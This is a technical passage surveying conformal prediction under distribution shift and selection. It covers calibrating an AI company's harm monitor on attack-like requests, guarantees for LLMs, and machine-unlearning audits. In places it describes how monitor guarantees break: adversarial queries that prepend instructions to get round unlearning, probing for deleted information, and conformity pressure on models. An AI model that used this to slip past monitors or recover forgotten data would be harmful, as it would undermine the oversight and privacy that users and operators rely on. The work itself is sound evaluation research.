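Coverage loss can be large even when the classifier is only slightly wrong. Suppose again that it gives attack-like requests a 97% probability of coming from the target, when the correct figure is 98.4%. The estimated weights then describe a target that is 14% ordinary, 41% sensitive and 45% attack-like, instead of 10%, 30% and 60%. The last term in the bound is 15.3 percentage points, so a nominal coverage of 90% guarantees only 74.7%. The actual loss may be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for every pattern of scores. But the analyst can't calculate even the bound without knowing the true weights.

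Clipping is especially suspect here because it can make the threshold finite while weakening the coverage guarantee. If the company caps the weights at 20, the share of weight that a new attack-like request places at infinity falls from 5.7% to 20/620, or 3.2%, and the threshold at α = 0.05 becomes finite. But the capped weights describe a target that is only a third attack-like, and the guaranteed coverage drops from 95% to 68.3%. The original infinite threshold correctly reflected how little information the calibration set contains about attacks.

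When overlap fails completely, some target requests could never appear in the source. A self-normalised failure rate omits these requests without warning. Weighted conformal prediction with correct weights gives such a request infinite weight and returns a prediction set containing every possible outcome, so coverage still holds. An estimated weight is usually finite, so the method usually loses this protection when weights are estimated.

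### Two chances to be right

Lei and Candès were interested in medical and social experiments, where researchers want to know how someone would have done under a treatment they didn't receive. People who received the treatment may differ from those who didn't, so predicting everyone's outcomes under treatment from the treated group alone is a covariate shift problem. *A Systematic Review of Conformal Inference Procedures for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Memmesheimer, Heuveline and Hesser, 2025) credits weighted exchangeability with increasing interest in conformal methods for such problems.

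The weight of a treated person is the inverse of the chance that someone with the same features would receive the treatment. In a randomised trial where everyone accepts their assigned treatment, the researchers set that chance, so the weights are exact and the coverage guarantee holds with a finite sample. The same is true when an AI auditor draws requests with recorded probabilities.

Without randomisation, the method of Lei and Candès can still give approximately the right coverage when the weights are wrong, provided its quantile estimates are accurate. It first estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome for each input, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles, then uses conformal prediction to widen or narrow all the intervals by the same margin. With accurate weights, this margin corrects for bad quantile estimates. If the quantile estimates are accurate, the interval already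 covers 90% of outcomes at every input, so the right margin is close to zero under any weighting and errors in the weights hardly matter. Coverage therefore approaches the nominal level in large samples if either the weights or the quantile estimates are good, subject to some technical conditions. Accurate quantiles also bring coverage close to the nominal level for most individual inputs.

They tested the method on simulated data with 10 or 100 features and 1,000 cases. Coverage was almost exactly the intended 95% in all eight settings, while a Bayesian method fell short when outcomes were noisier for some inputs than for others. This is encouraging for inputs with many features, but the chance of treatment in these simulations depended on only one feature and ranged from 25% to 50%. No weight was therefore more than twice another, whereas the largest weight in the running example is 540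 times the smallest.

Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, build the second chance into the choice of threshold. Let m(x, t) be a model's estimate of the probability that the score is at or below t for input x. Their approach looks for the t at which

E_Q[m(X, t)] + E_P[w(X) · (1{S ≤ t} − m(X, t))] = 1 − α,

where 1{S ≤ t} is 1 if the score is at or below t and 0 otherwise. This is the doubly robust estimator from the section on importance weighting, applied to coverage instead of the failure rate. Its bias depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in m. Roughly speaking, two errors of 10% combine into one of 1%.

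They also prove that the guarantee has to be weakened in some way. Unless the analyst fully knows either the shift or the distribution of outcomes given the input, any method that guarantees coverage in finite samples will, with high probability, produce an infinitely large prediction set for a numerical outcome. Doubly robust methods therefore guarantee correct coverage only in the limit as the sample grows.

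For the company in the running example, the two chances are closely connected because the weights and the outcome model both matter most for attack-like requests. The outcome model would have to learn how the monitor errs on attacks from very few examples. If attack-like requests are both hard to recognise and hard to grade, both estimates may be poor for these requests.

### Text and other high-dimensional inputs

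Near-perfect separation is also a problem with language models. If a classifier can easily tell target prompts from calibration prompts, a new prompt's estimated weight will be far larger than those of the calibration prompts, and the new prompt's prediction set will contain every answer.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, changed the method to avoid this. They represent each prompt by a list of 384 numbers that captures its meaning, and train a classifier on those numbers to estimate the weights. They then replace each new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so all new prompts share one threshold.

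They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, in a version with 17 subjects and six possible answers per question. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 open models, aiming for 90% coverage. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half of the pairs. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made severe shortfalls less common, while the prediction sets grew only modestly. Other choices of embedding model and classifier gave similar results.

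This is one of the broadest tests of weighting on language models, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from weighting the right questions. The method also places extra weight at infinity, which raises the threshold regardless of which questions get the most weight. Lin and colleagues found that reducing this extra weight could bring back low coverage for very different subjects, which suggests that it accounts for a good part of the improvement. They argue that the method doesn't merely enlarge every set, because coverage improved most where it had been worst. But very different subjects also tend to produce the most uneven weights, and so the most weight at infinity. Their main comparison was with ordinary conformal prediction. A comparison with an unweighted method whose sets were equally large would help separate the benefit of weighting the right questions from the effect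 of a higher threshold.

The change also gives up the exact guarantee. Suppose the calibration weights again total 1,000, with a largest weight of 60, and a new prompt has a true weight of 600. Its share at infinity should be 600/1,600, or 37.5%, which would make the threshold infinite at α = 0.10. Replacing 600 with 60 reduces the share to 5.7% and makes the threshold finite. This happens for the prompts about which the calibration set contains the least information. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1−α minus a gap, which depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects. Measuring that gap requires labelled cases from the target.

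Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a different way to handle high-dimensional inputs, which works if the shift comes entirely from a simple variable. If reviewers choose requests by group and otherwise at random, a request's weight depends only on its group, and the analyst never has to compare the probabilities of whole texts. The monitor can still read the full text to predict the grade. An outside organisation would only have to disclose the proportion of requests in each group, not the group of each request. Their example is a hospital that keeps a sensitive patient variable private but reports how common it is. As with post-stratification, the weights correct only the mix of groups, so the threshold will still be too low if the reviewers pick harder cases within a group.

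*KMM-CP* (2026) estimates the weights without training a classifier. It uses kernel mean matching, which chooses weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the target inputs on average. The method still requires the calibration and target distributions to overlap.

Accounting for uncertainty in the weights can greatly reduce how often a method can certify a system. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied question-answering systems that may decline to answer. Their method tries to certify that the share of wrong answers stays below a limit and that the system answers a minimum share of questions. If it can't certify both, it refuses to certify either. In 1,024 synthetic settings, it certified 583 when it had the true weights and only 8 when it had to estimate them, with no violations in either case. Even those 8 rely on the assumption that the shift acts only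 through groups fixed in advance. In a test on real text, with calibration questions about Wikipedia passages and target questions about news articles, the method refused to certify the system.

Weighting also has no effect when the model's responses change but the distribution of inputs used to compute the weights does not. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), a model answers the same questions in calibration and testing, but in testing it also sees other participants' answers, which pressure it to agree. Because the questions are the same, every weight is 1 and the weighted threshold equals the ordinary one, even though the model now responds to them differently. An analyst could treat the other participants' messages as part of the input, which would make the change a covariate shift, but would then need to know how likely each message is to appear in use. If an adversary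 writes the messages, there may be no fixed distribution to estimate.

Unlabelled inputs alone can't reveal a change of this kind. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), which studies weighted risk control with an estimated shift, concludes that a labelled audit is needed to find what unlabelled checks miss. Even a small audit would help. If 25 of 100 labelled target cases are misses when the operator promised at most 10%, something is wrong with the weights or with the assumption of covariate shift.

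### Coverage for a whole class of shifts

Weighted conformal prediction prepares for one target. An operator who doesn't know which requests reviewers will pick might prefer a threshold that works for many targets at once. Let C be 1 if the prediction set contains the true outcome and 0 otherwise. The operator can choose a class of non-negative functions f and require, for every f in the class, that

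E_P[f(X) · (C − (1 − α))] ≥ 0.

If the class contains the importance weight w, setting f = w gives E_Q[C] ≥ 1 − α, which is the coverage guarantee on the target. This is the prediction-set counterpart of the multicalibration condition, and it works for the same reason.

Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès developed a conformal method for classes of this kind, in which the threshold is a fitted function of the input. With one function for each of the three groups in the running example, the method requires 95% coverage in each group, which can be met by giving each group its own threshold. These thresholds maintain 95% coverage under any shift that changes only the mix of groups.

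Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every possible shift of a given type is stronger than a guarantee for one known shift, so the sets will be very large unless there are many calibration cases of each kind. In the running example, getting a finite attack-like threshold at 5% requires about 1,140 random requests for the reviewers' particular mix and about 1,900 for any mix of the three groups. If the company also wants protection against changes in the mix of five equally common types of attack, each type needs 19 cases of its own, which would require about 9,500 random requests. A class containing every possible function would require coverage at every input, and the impossibility result for continuous inputs would apply.

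A class can also leave out shifts that seem to belong to it. Suppose each function in the class adds a term for the type of request to a term for its language. Raking produces weights that multiply a factor for type by a factor for language, and the class generally excludes these weights because such a product can't usually be written as a sum of that form. An operator who expects both features to shift together needs to include their combinations and have enough cases for each.

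Lin and colleagues object that related work by Cherian and colleagues requires the analyst to specify the shift explicitly, which they consider infeasible for prompts. The objection is fair if the specification has to cover every way texts can differ. It is weaker when the operator can name a few groups that matter, such as requests about medicine or from children, and can label cases from each.

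An operator can also ask for coverage near a particular request rather than for named groups. Tibshirani and colleagues treat requests similar to a chosen one as the target, so calibration cases closer to it count for more. The guarantee then applies on average to requests in that neighbourhood, and a different centre requires a new calculation. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a version that picks a random centre near each new input and guarantees coverage on average over the inputs that could have led to that centre. A smaller neighbourhood brings the guarantee closer to the individual request but leaves fewer calibration cases with appreciable weight. For an unusual attack prompt, a finite threshold may require a neighbourhood so wide that it includes ordinary requests.

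## Guarantees about forgetting when people choose what to delete

People can also select cases by asking a company to delete their data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. Removing a record from a database doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. Machine unlearning is meant to change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records, called the forget set. The most reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data, called the retain set, but doing so for every request could cost far too much for a large model. Approximate methods adjust the existing model instead, for example by training it to predict the forget set badly.

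A company might then promise that its model will reveal deleted information in at most 1% of its answers. Whether calibration can support that promise depends on which records people ask the company to delete and what they ask the model afterward.

### Random deletion is the easy case

Suppose a company deletes a random sample of its training records and retrains the model without them. The new model is trained on neither the deleted records nor the held-out calibration cases. If all the records were exchangeable before the deletion, the deleted and held-out ones still are, so a guarantee calibrated on the held-out cases covers the deleted ones too.

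*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) proves that a retrained model's accuracy on a random forget set is unlikely to differ much from its accuracy on test data. An unlearning method that forces accuracy on such a set well below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one.

Real deletion requests are rarely random. A person may ask for deletion because a chatbot repeated their address, because a friend made the same request, or because their records are unusual enough to identify them. Yet researchers often evaluate unlearning by deleting uniformly random records, as Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*. Some benchmarks include harder cases. *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning* (2026) tests "adversarial" deletion, but it uses the term for one fixed forget set, ranked in advance using the original model,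 so no request depends on what the unlearning does.

### Requesters who react or coordinate

Cianfarani and Cohen define two ways requests can depart from this picture. Requests are adaptive if they can depend on earlier updates to the model. In their example, Alice tries a new chatbot and decides to leave her data in. After several weeks of updates, the chatbot starts repeating her personal information, and she asks for deletion. Requests are collective if they can draw on knowledge of the whole training set, as when a guild of romance authors votes to withdraw all its members' novels.

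The first model analysed memorises the correct label for every group in its training data and guesses on the rest. One remaining record is enough for the model to get a group right, so requesters do damage only by deleting a whole group. Suppose there are two equally important groups of about 500 records each, with some random variation in size, and requesters may delete 500 records. Each group has a roughly even chance of being small enough to delete. An individual who doesn't know the sizes has to pick a group blindly and succeeds about half the time. Coordinated requesters pick the smaller group and fail only if both are too large, so they succeed about three quarters of the time. Coordination therefore increases the expected damage by about 50%. The largest effect found for adaptivity among individual requesters was about 6%.

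Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs, deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, and retrained after each batch. The classifier's original accuracy was roughly 88%.

| How the requester chose photographs | Accuracy after 9,000 deletions |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| By estimated value to the model, ranked once | 81.6% |
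| By estimated value, ranked again after each batch | 62.7% |

The estimate of value was an approximate Shapley value, which measures how much adding a photograph to subsets of the other data improves accuracy on average. Deleting photographs according to a single ranking lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points more than random deletion. Ranking them again after each batch lowered it by 20.5 points more.

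In theory, collective requesters gain nothing by adapting their requests as they go if the company retrains exactly, because anyone who knows all the data could plan the best sequence in advance. The experiment doesn't contradict this, because the theorem compares the best possible requesters, whereas ranking by Shapley value is a rule of thumb that works better when the requester can keep updating the ranking.

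The requester who caused the drop to 62.7% knew the whole training set and was trying to lower the model's accuracy. Cianfarani and Cohen also simulated requesters with more ordinary motives, such as people whose photographs the model classified most confidently and people whose presence in the training data an attacker could most easily detect. These requesters did about as much damage as random ones, even when they could react to updates. A version of the Shapley requester without access to the real training set did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were noisy. The damage was also much smaller with SCRUB, an approximate unlearning method, than with exact retraining. The experiments covered one dataset and one type of network, and Cianfarani and Cohen call them a proof of concept.

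Still, a company that had measured the effect of 9,000 random deletions would have expected to lose about 5 points of accuracy, and the worst requester's deletions lowered it by 25 points. Any conformal threshold set before the deletions would also be out of date, because its scores came from a different model. Recalibrating on held-out cases after each update restores the guarantee for new cases from the source distribution P, but it doesn't cover the deleted records. Three recent methods try to provide some assurance about those.

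### FROC and its reference set

*FROC* (Goh, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) helps developers choose settings for an unlearning method, such as how aggressively to change the model. It gives each setting a risk score that rises if the model hasn't forgotten enough or has become worse on the retain set. It then uses a reference set that shares no records with the forget set to compute an upper limit on the risk.

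Even if the limit were a valid confidence bound, it would cover only cases like those in the reference set, and a selected forget set may consist of cases that are rare there. By the earlier α/s bound, a 5% limit on reference cases is then compatible with complete failure on the deleted ones. Goh and colleagues measure the model's average loss and accuracy on the forget set, but they use only the reference set in the confidence calculation.

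The paper describes the inequality as a "risk-budget constraint" for comparing settings, not as a formal guarantee. This caution is justified even without selection, because the formula is designed for losses between 0 and 1 and the paper's risk score has no upper limit. In tests on three language models, the estimated risk also grew as the test distribution moved further from the reference distribution. The paper leaves tolerance to such shifts, and provable guarantees, to future work.

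### Unlearning while the model answers

In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) check the model's answers and leave its parameters unchanged. The company tells the model which person or topic to avoid, and a second language model, the verifier, scores how well each answer avoids it.

1. For each calibration prompt, the model writes an answer. If the score is too low, the model receives the verifier's reasons and tries again.
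2. The company counts the attempts each prompt needs before the verifier accepts an answer.
3. It sorts these counts and takes the conformal quantile as the maximum number of attempts, T.
4. In use, the model stops at the first acceptable answer. If it reaches T attempts without one, it returns the answer with the best score.

The number of attempts serves as the nonconformity score, so the rank argument applies. If new prompts and calibration prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution, the verifier will accept the final answer for at least a fraction 1−α of new prompts. If the verifier misjudges at most a fraction ε of answers, the guarantee falls to 1−α−ε. For example, a 90% guarantee becomes 85% with 5% verifier errors.

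The population here consists of prompts rather than deleted records. Two of the three benchmarks use questions about famous people, 200 in one and 100 in the other. People who want a company to forget them are usually not famous, and questions about them may need more or fewer attempts.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested two sizes of Google's Gemma model on seven sets of questions, aiming for 90% coverage. Coverage ranged from 80.7% to 96.4% and was below 90% in 7 of the 14 settings. Small shortfalls are normal for a single calibration set. The lowest figure came from questions about dangerous chemistry, where the calibration set had only about 41 questions (10% of 408). Random calibration sets of that size would give coverage of 80.7% or less about 3% of the time, so one such result among 14 isn't surprising.

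These tests can't show what happens when exchangeability fails, because the calibration questions were a sample of the same questions used for testing. Another test comes closer, using nine kinds of adversarial query designed to get round unlearning, for example by adding instructions before the question. Calibrating on all nine together gave a maximum of 12 attempts. Calibrating on each kind separately gave maximums from 6.4 to 15, three of them above 12. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report that coverage was "marginally affected" for those three and conclude that adversarial attacks have limited practical impact.

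This conclusion is too strong. The calibration set already contained all nine kinds of attack, so the test covered a change in their proportions but not a new kind of attack. If the company had calibrated only on the easiest kind, in which the query ends with a phrase that encourages the model to comply, it would have stopped after six or seven attempts. Queries with added instructions at the start needed 6.6 attempts on average, so many would have run out of attempts before the verifier accepted an answer.

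### Unlearning a whole group

*Conformal Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Jamal and Tay, 2025) defines forgetting by what the prediction sets leave out. After unlearning, the sets should contain the true label for at least a share 1−α of retained cases and omit it for at least a share β of cases in the forget group. That group might be a discontinued product category or all the data from one user.

The two aims can conflict. The calibration set in this method includes the forget group in its usual proportion, s, and the prediction sets may miss at most a share α of all true labels. The group's miss rate therefore can't exceed α/s, as before, but now the company wants it to reach that limit. At α = 5%, a model can in principle miss every case in a group that makes up 5% of the data, but the highest miss rate the method can guarantee for a group that makes up 10% is one half.

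The guarantee also requires the calibration cases to be exchangeable with the cases used in unlearning. Alkhatib and colleagues suggest reserving held-out cases from every class or group during training. They exclude random subsets and isolated records from the method, because a model that generalises well will still predict a single deleted record correctly. Someone who wants one photograph deleted therefore gets no guarantee, though a user whose records share a recognisable feature might get one if the company has held out enough of them.

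One experiment shows why the choice of cases matters. Using 100 categories of images, Alkhatib and colleagues made a classifier forget either five clusters of similar images or five whole categories. They used images from outside the original training data to do this, then measured how often the prediction sets left out the true label. (They counted only sets of 50 labels or fewer.)

| Images from the forget group | Five clusters | Five categories |
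|---|---|---|
| Used in the unlearning | 97% | 100% |
| In the original training data | 58% | 79% |
| Never used | 59% | 82% |

Forgetting looked almost complete on the images used in the unlearning, but the forgetting rate was below 60% on other images from the same clusters. Another method left out the true label for all the cluster images used in the unlearning, but for only 14% of the unseen ones.

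Researchers disagree about whether a model should fail on deleted data. Alkhatib and colleagues found that a classifier retrained without five clusters correctly labeled only about 35% of held-out images from those clusters, yet its prediction sets still contained the true label for 91% of them. They call this "fake conformal unlearning". In a later position paper, *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026), Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay argue that users care about what a model produces, not what it trained on. They show an image generator trained on openly licensed images producing pictures of SpongeBob SquarePants. Deleting data and retraining couldn't fix this, because the character was absent from the training data.

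Ye (2026) takes the opposite position in *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?*, arguing that when a financial firm's data licence expires, the right target for deletion is the model the firm would have had without the data. In one case, a model retrained without 2020 data still predicted which stocks were volatile that year, with a rank correlation of 0.51, compared with 0.55 for a model trained on 2020 data. Forcing the predictions closer to noise would only have made the forecaster worse.

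Each side is right about a different promise. A firm whose licence to use some data has expired has to show that the data no longer influence its model, so the deleted data should be compared with data the model never used. Someone whose address a chatbot can work out from other sources wants it to stop giving the address, so the relevant test is how it answers the questions people will ask.

### When true deletion fails the test

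Auditors often use a membership-inference test to check whether deleted records still influence a model. The test uses how well the model predicts a record to estimate whether the model was trained on it. Auditors run the test on the deleted records and on records the model never trained on, then compute the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the test ranks a random record from one set above a random record from the other. The AUC is 0.5 if the test can't distinguish the two sets, and many evaluations treat a value near 0.5 as evidence of forgetting.

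Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this on models that had certainly forgotten the records. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 text records, then fine-tuned fresh copies of the same base models without 200 of them. This is exact retraining with respect to the fine-tuning data, so a valid test should give an AUC near 0.5.

| Benchmark and comparison records | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
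|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, original comparison | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, original comparison | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, matched comparison | – | 0.523 |

On BookMIA, the test could easily tell the deleted records from the comparison records, since an AUC of 0.122 is as informative as one of 0.878. An auditor who trusted the test would have concluded that the deletion had failed, but the problem was probably the choice of comparison records. BookMIA sorts books by whether they were likely to be in a model's pretraining data. The deleted and retained records came from the "likely" pool, and the comparison records came from the "unlikely" pool. Fine-tuning on 800 retained records from the "likely" pool probably also improved the models' predictions for other records in that pool, including the deleted ones.

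Gulati and Wunder then compared the deleted records with unused ones from the same pool, and the AUC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They made this comparison after seeing the failure and for only one model, so it supports the explanation in that case but does not show that BookMIA always has this problem. Testing the models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC was then about 0.46 on both benchmarks.

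A model can also pass a test without having selectively forgotten anything. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of one approximate method on ArxivMIA, and four gave an average AUC near 0.5. But those four damaged the model so badly that its perplexity on retained text, a measure of how poorly it predicts, rose by factors from about 13 to 49 million. Their full audit also required the change to be concentrated on the deleted records and the model to remain useful. None of the settings they tried for three approximate methods passed that audit on ArxivMIA.

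The forget sets in this audit were random samples from one pool, so unused records from that pool were a suitable comparison. For real deletion requests, an auditor would need records from people who would have asked for deletion but whose data the model never used. Those records are much harder to find than another sample of books.

Deletion is also harder to verify when requests are small. *RULER* (2026) found that one of its verification scores varied more than seven times as much between forget sets of 12 or fewer records, the size that individual GDPR requests can produce, as between sets of 1,000 or more. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested the deletion of single records by exact retraining and found that a membership test could miss a real deletion. In one case, the test detected the deletion only after the evaluation used 256-dimensional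 internal representations of the data. Ye warns that if a model hardly memorised the deleted data, the test may find no difference even between models trained with and without them. Finding no trace of deleted data may therefore reflect a weak test.

### Can methods for shifted data repair the guarantee?

In their position paper, Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees about outputs usually require calibration and deployment data to be exchangeable. They say this can fail "under adversarial probing of the forget set", where someone deliberately looks for prompts that bring deleted information back. They call the limitation substantive but "methodologically manageable", and point to conformal methods designed for shifted or non-exchangeable data.

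The reply works best for the choice of records because a deletion request, unlike a future attack, arrives with the record attached. A company can therefore compare the requests with its held-out cases and estimate importance weights. Suppose medical posts make up 1% of the held-out cases but 30% of the deletion requests. Each medical post then has a weight of 30, and weighted conformal prediction can give these posts a finite threshold at α = 5% with about 570 random held-out cases.

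But that guarantee averages over all requests. A promise to one requester, or about one small group, needs held-out cases from that requester or group. If the company holds out 1% of its data and a user has contributed 4,000 posts, it will have about 40 held-out posts from that user. With 40 posts, the company can't guarantee any α below 1/41, or about 2.4%. The position paper's example of a useful promise, that a system reveals a user's private information at most 1% of the time, would need at least 99 held-out posts. A user with 12 posts would probably have none in the held-out set, and a user who wants everything erased may object to the company keeping any posts for testing.

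The model also trained on the deleted records but never on the held-out ones. This difference doesn't matter after exact retraining, but after approximate unlearning the model may still contain traces of the deleted records, which held-out records can't reveal. If the company assumes that the two kinds of records are exchangeable, it is therefore assuming part of what it is trying to prove.

It could instead run practice deletions by choosing extra training records at random, unlearning them together with the requested ones, and using them as calibration cases. The extra records would be exchangeable with the requested ones if people asked for deletion at random within each recorded group.

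The reason for a request can break this assumption too. Alice asked for deletion because the model was repeating her data, which is selection on the outcome. Suppose a model can reproduce the records of 2% of users, and those users are 20 times as likely as others to request deletion. The share among requesters is then

(0.02 × 20) / (0.02 × 20 + 0.98) = 29%.

Weights based on topic or age would still give 2% if memorisation were unrelated to either. Ye's experiments show how much memorisation can vary with what someone deletes. In all five types of forecasting model, removing the crisis year 2020 revealed the most memorisation, while removing calm years revealed almost none. A firm that had practised deleting only calm years would have had little warning about 2020.

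In this respect a company is better placed than someone analysing an ordinary survey, because it has both the record and the model. It can measure how well the model reproduces each record before deleting it, and include the result in the weights. In the example, memorised records would have a weight of about 14.5. Getting a finite threshold for them would take about 276 practice deletions at α = 5% and about 1,435 at α = 1%. This works only if the measurement captures everything about the request that predicts how hard the record is to forget. Otherwise the company needs a bound on the effect of what it hasn't measured.

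The reply is weakest for the probing itself, because the company can't observe the prompts in advance. Methods for non-exchangeable data can still give a guarantee, but they subtract a penalty for the mismatch. In the version that Alkhatib and colleagues describe in their earlier paper,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ ω̃ᵢ dᵢ.

Here ω̃ᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration case i. The distance dᵢ, from 0 to 1, measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if case i swaps places with the new case. With 40 equally weighted calibration cases and a distance of 0.3 for each, a 95% guarantee falls to about 66%. The company doesn't know the distances. A prober who keeps rewording a question until the model reveals the answer is searching for prompts that make the distances large.

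## When the selection reacts to the model or to the calibration data

Someone who keeps rewording a question bases each attempt on the last reply. Other selections depend on the model or the data in a more orderly way. For example, a company may release only the outputs its monitor rates safest, or let a model decide which experiment to run next. If the selection follows a rule that someone can write down, calibration can account for it.

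### The ten safest outputs

Suppose the harm monitor from the opening section grades 1,000 new outputs and the company releases only the ten with the lowest predicted grades. The raters' grades follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The monitor's errors also follow a bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10, and are unrelated to the raters' grades. A large random calibration set would give a 95% margin of about 16 points.

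The ten released outputs have an average predicted grade of about 12 but an average true grade of about 31. That average error of about 19 points is larger than the margin, and about six of the ten exceed their supposed 95% limit. The monitor is still as accurate as before on random outputs, but these ten were released because they ranked lowest, and an output ranks that low partly because it is mild and partly because the monitor underrated it.

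*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites a drug discovery case in which more than 30% of the prediction sets that marked a compound as active were wrong, despite a nominal error rate of 1%.

### Why one weight function is not enough

The proof for weighted conformal prediction uses the probability that each case is the new one, and it assumes that Q was fixed before anyone saw the calibration data. If those data influence the selection, Q depends on them, so treating a different case as the new one changes the calibration set and therefore Q.

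In the running example, a tester looks at the calibration results and draws the next request from whichever group had more failures, ordinary or sensitive, choosing the sensitive group in a tie. Both groups had nine failures, so the tester draws a sensitive request. A fixed weight function for this target gives each of the 90 sensitive calibration requests a weight of 1/0.09, or about 11.1, and all other requests a weight of zero.

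Suppose a sensitive calibration request that failed had been the new request, and the tester's actual new request had been in the calibration set. If the tester's request didn't fail, the sensitive group would have only eight failures, and the tester would have drawn from the ordinary group instead. The calibration request could not have been the new one, so its weight should be zero. If the tester's request did fail, the count stays at nine and the weight is 11.1. The correct weight depends on the rest of the data and on an outcome nobody knows yet, so the analyst has to try each possible outcome.

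### Calibrating on cases the rule would also have selected

Jin and Ren's method handles rules that select from a batch of new cases. It aims for selection-conditional coverage, meaning that when the rule selects a case, the prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1−α. For each selected case and each trial outcome, it works as follows:

1. Swap the selected case with one of the calibration cases. The calibration case joins the batch, and the selected case joins the calibration set with the trial outcome.
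2. Run the selection rule again on the swapped data.
3. Keep the calibration case if the rule now selects it.
4. Do this for every calibration case. The ones kept form the reference set.
5. Compute an ordinary conformal threshold from the reference set, and include the trial outcome in the prediction set if its score is at or below the threshold.

Given that the rule made a selection, every member of the reference set was equally likely to be the selected case, so the rank argument applies within that set.

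When the selection is the ten safest outputs in a batch, a calibration output survives the swap if its predicted grade is below that of the eleventh-safest. About 11 of 1,000 calibration outputs will survive. With only these 11 as reference cases, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/12, or 8.3%. For a 10% error rate, the margin is the largest error among the 11, typically about 31 points, compared with 13 if the company used all its calibration outputs. Guaranteeing a 5% error rate takes 19 reference cases, which requires about 1,700 calibration outputs.

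This rule uses only predicted grades, so the reference set is the same for every trial outcome. If the company instead released outputs whose conformal limit was below 30, the rule would also depend on the calibration outcomes. With ten selected outputs, 1,000 calibration outputs and 101 possible grades, a direct search would then run the rule about a million times. Jin and Ren derive shortcuts for several common types of rule, including this one.

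The operator must be able to run the selection rule on hypothetical data, but doesn't need a formula for the selection probabilities. If a committee reads the results and chooses ten outputs by discussion, the operator has no rule to rerun. The selection also must not depend on the order of the calibration cases, and the new case must have been exchangeable with them before the selection.

In tests on 41,127 compounds screened against HIV, ordinary conformal prediction with one nonconformity score missed too often for the compounds with the lowest predicted activity and was overcautious for those with the highest. Another score reversed the pattern. Jin and Ren also selected intensive-care patients whose predicted length of stay had an interval of at most five days. These intervals missed the true length of stay too often, and recalibrating on the reference set restored coverage by widening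 them. Any operator who lets a system act alone only when its prediction set is small could have the same problem.

### When a model picks the next inputs

A model can also generate the next case instead of choosing it from a batch. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model to the results and uses the model to propose a brighter protein. The paper calls this feedback covariate shift, because the brightness of any given protein stays the same but the distribution of proposed proteins depends on the data used to fit the model.

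Write Q_D for the distribution of proposals that a data set D leads to. The weight of case i is then

Q_D(xᵢ)/P(xᵢ), where D is the data without case i but with the new input and its trial outcome.

Computing each weight therefore requires refitting the engineer's model to slightly different data. With 384 measured proteins and 111 trial values for brightness, that takes 385 × 111 fits, or about 43,000. For two common kinds of model, ridge regression and Gaussian processes, each prediction is a linear function of the trial value, so 385 fits are enough.

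Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein whose brightness was already known. For blue fluorescence, with a target of 90%, coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the intervals were hardly wider than necessary. With little data and aggressive design, however, many intervals spanned the whole range of brightness. Fixed weights, which don't guarantee coverage here, tended to give wider intervals than the correct weights. Ignoring the feedback therefore made the intervals less informative in these experiments without pushing coverage below the target, but that isn't guaranteed elsewhere. The two methods give nearly the same results when replacing one measurement barely changes the proposals.

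Splitting the data avoids the difficulty. If the engineer fits the model to one part and calibrates on another that played no role in the design, the distribution of proposals does not depend on the calibration cases, so ordinary importance weights are valid again. In a second experiment, on virus proteins, this gave coverage very close to 90% with 10,000 calibration cases. At the most aggressive setting, though, more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite.

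An AI developer can do the same by keeping a calibration set away from the people or systems that choose the test prompts. But using results from that set to choose the next prompts reintroduces the feedback.

### Repeated rounds

Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the method to models that choose an input, learn its outcome, update and choose again. Given the n+1 cases but not their order, the probability that case i came last is

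(total probability of the orderings that end with case i) / (total probability of all orderings).

Using these probabilities as weights guarantees coverage for any joint distribution that has a density. Under exchangeability, every ordering is equally likely and each weight reduces to 1/(n+1). Without such an assumption, computing the weights requires knowing the joint distribution and summing over every possible ordering of the cases, and 21 cases have about 51 quintillion orderings.

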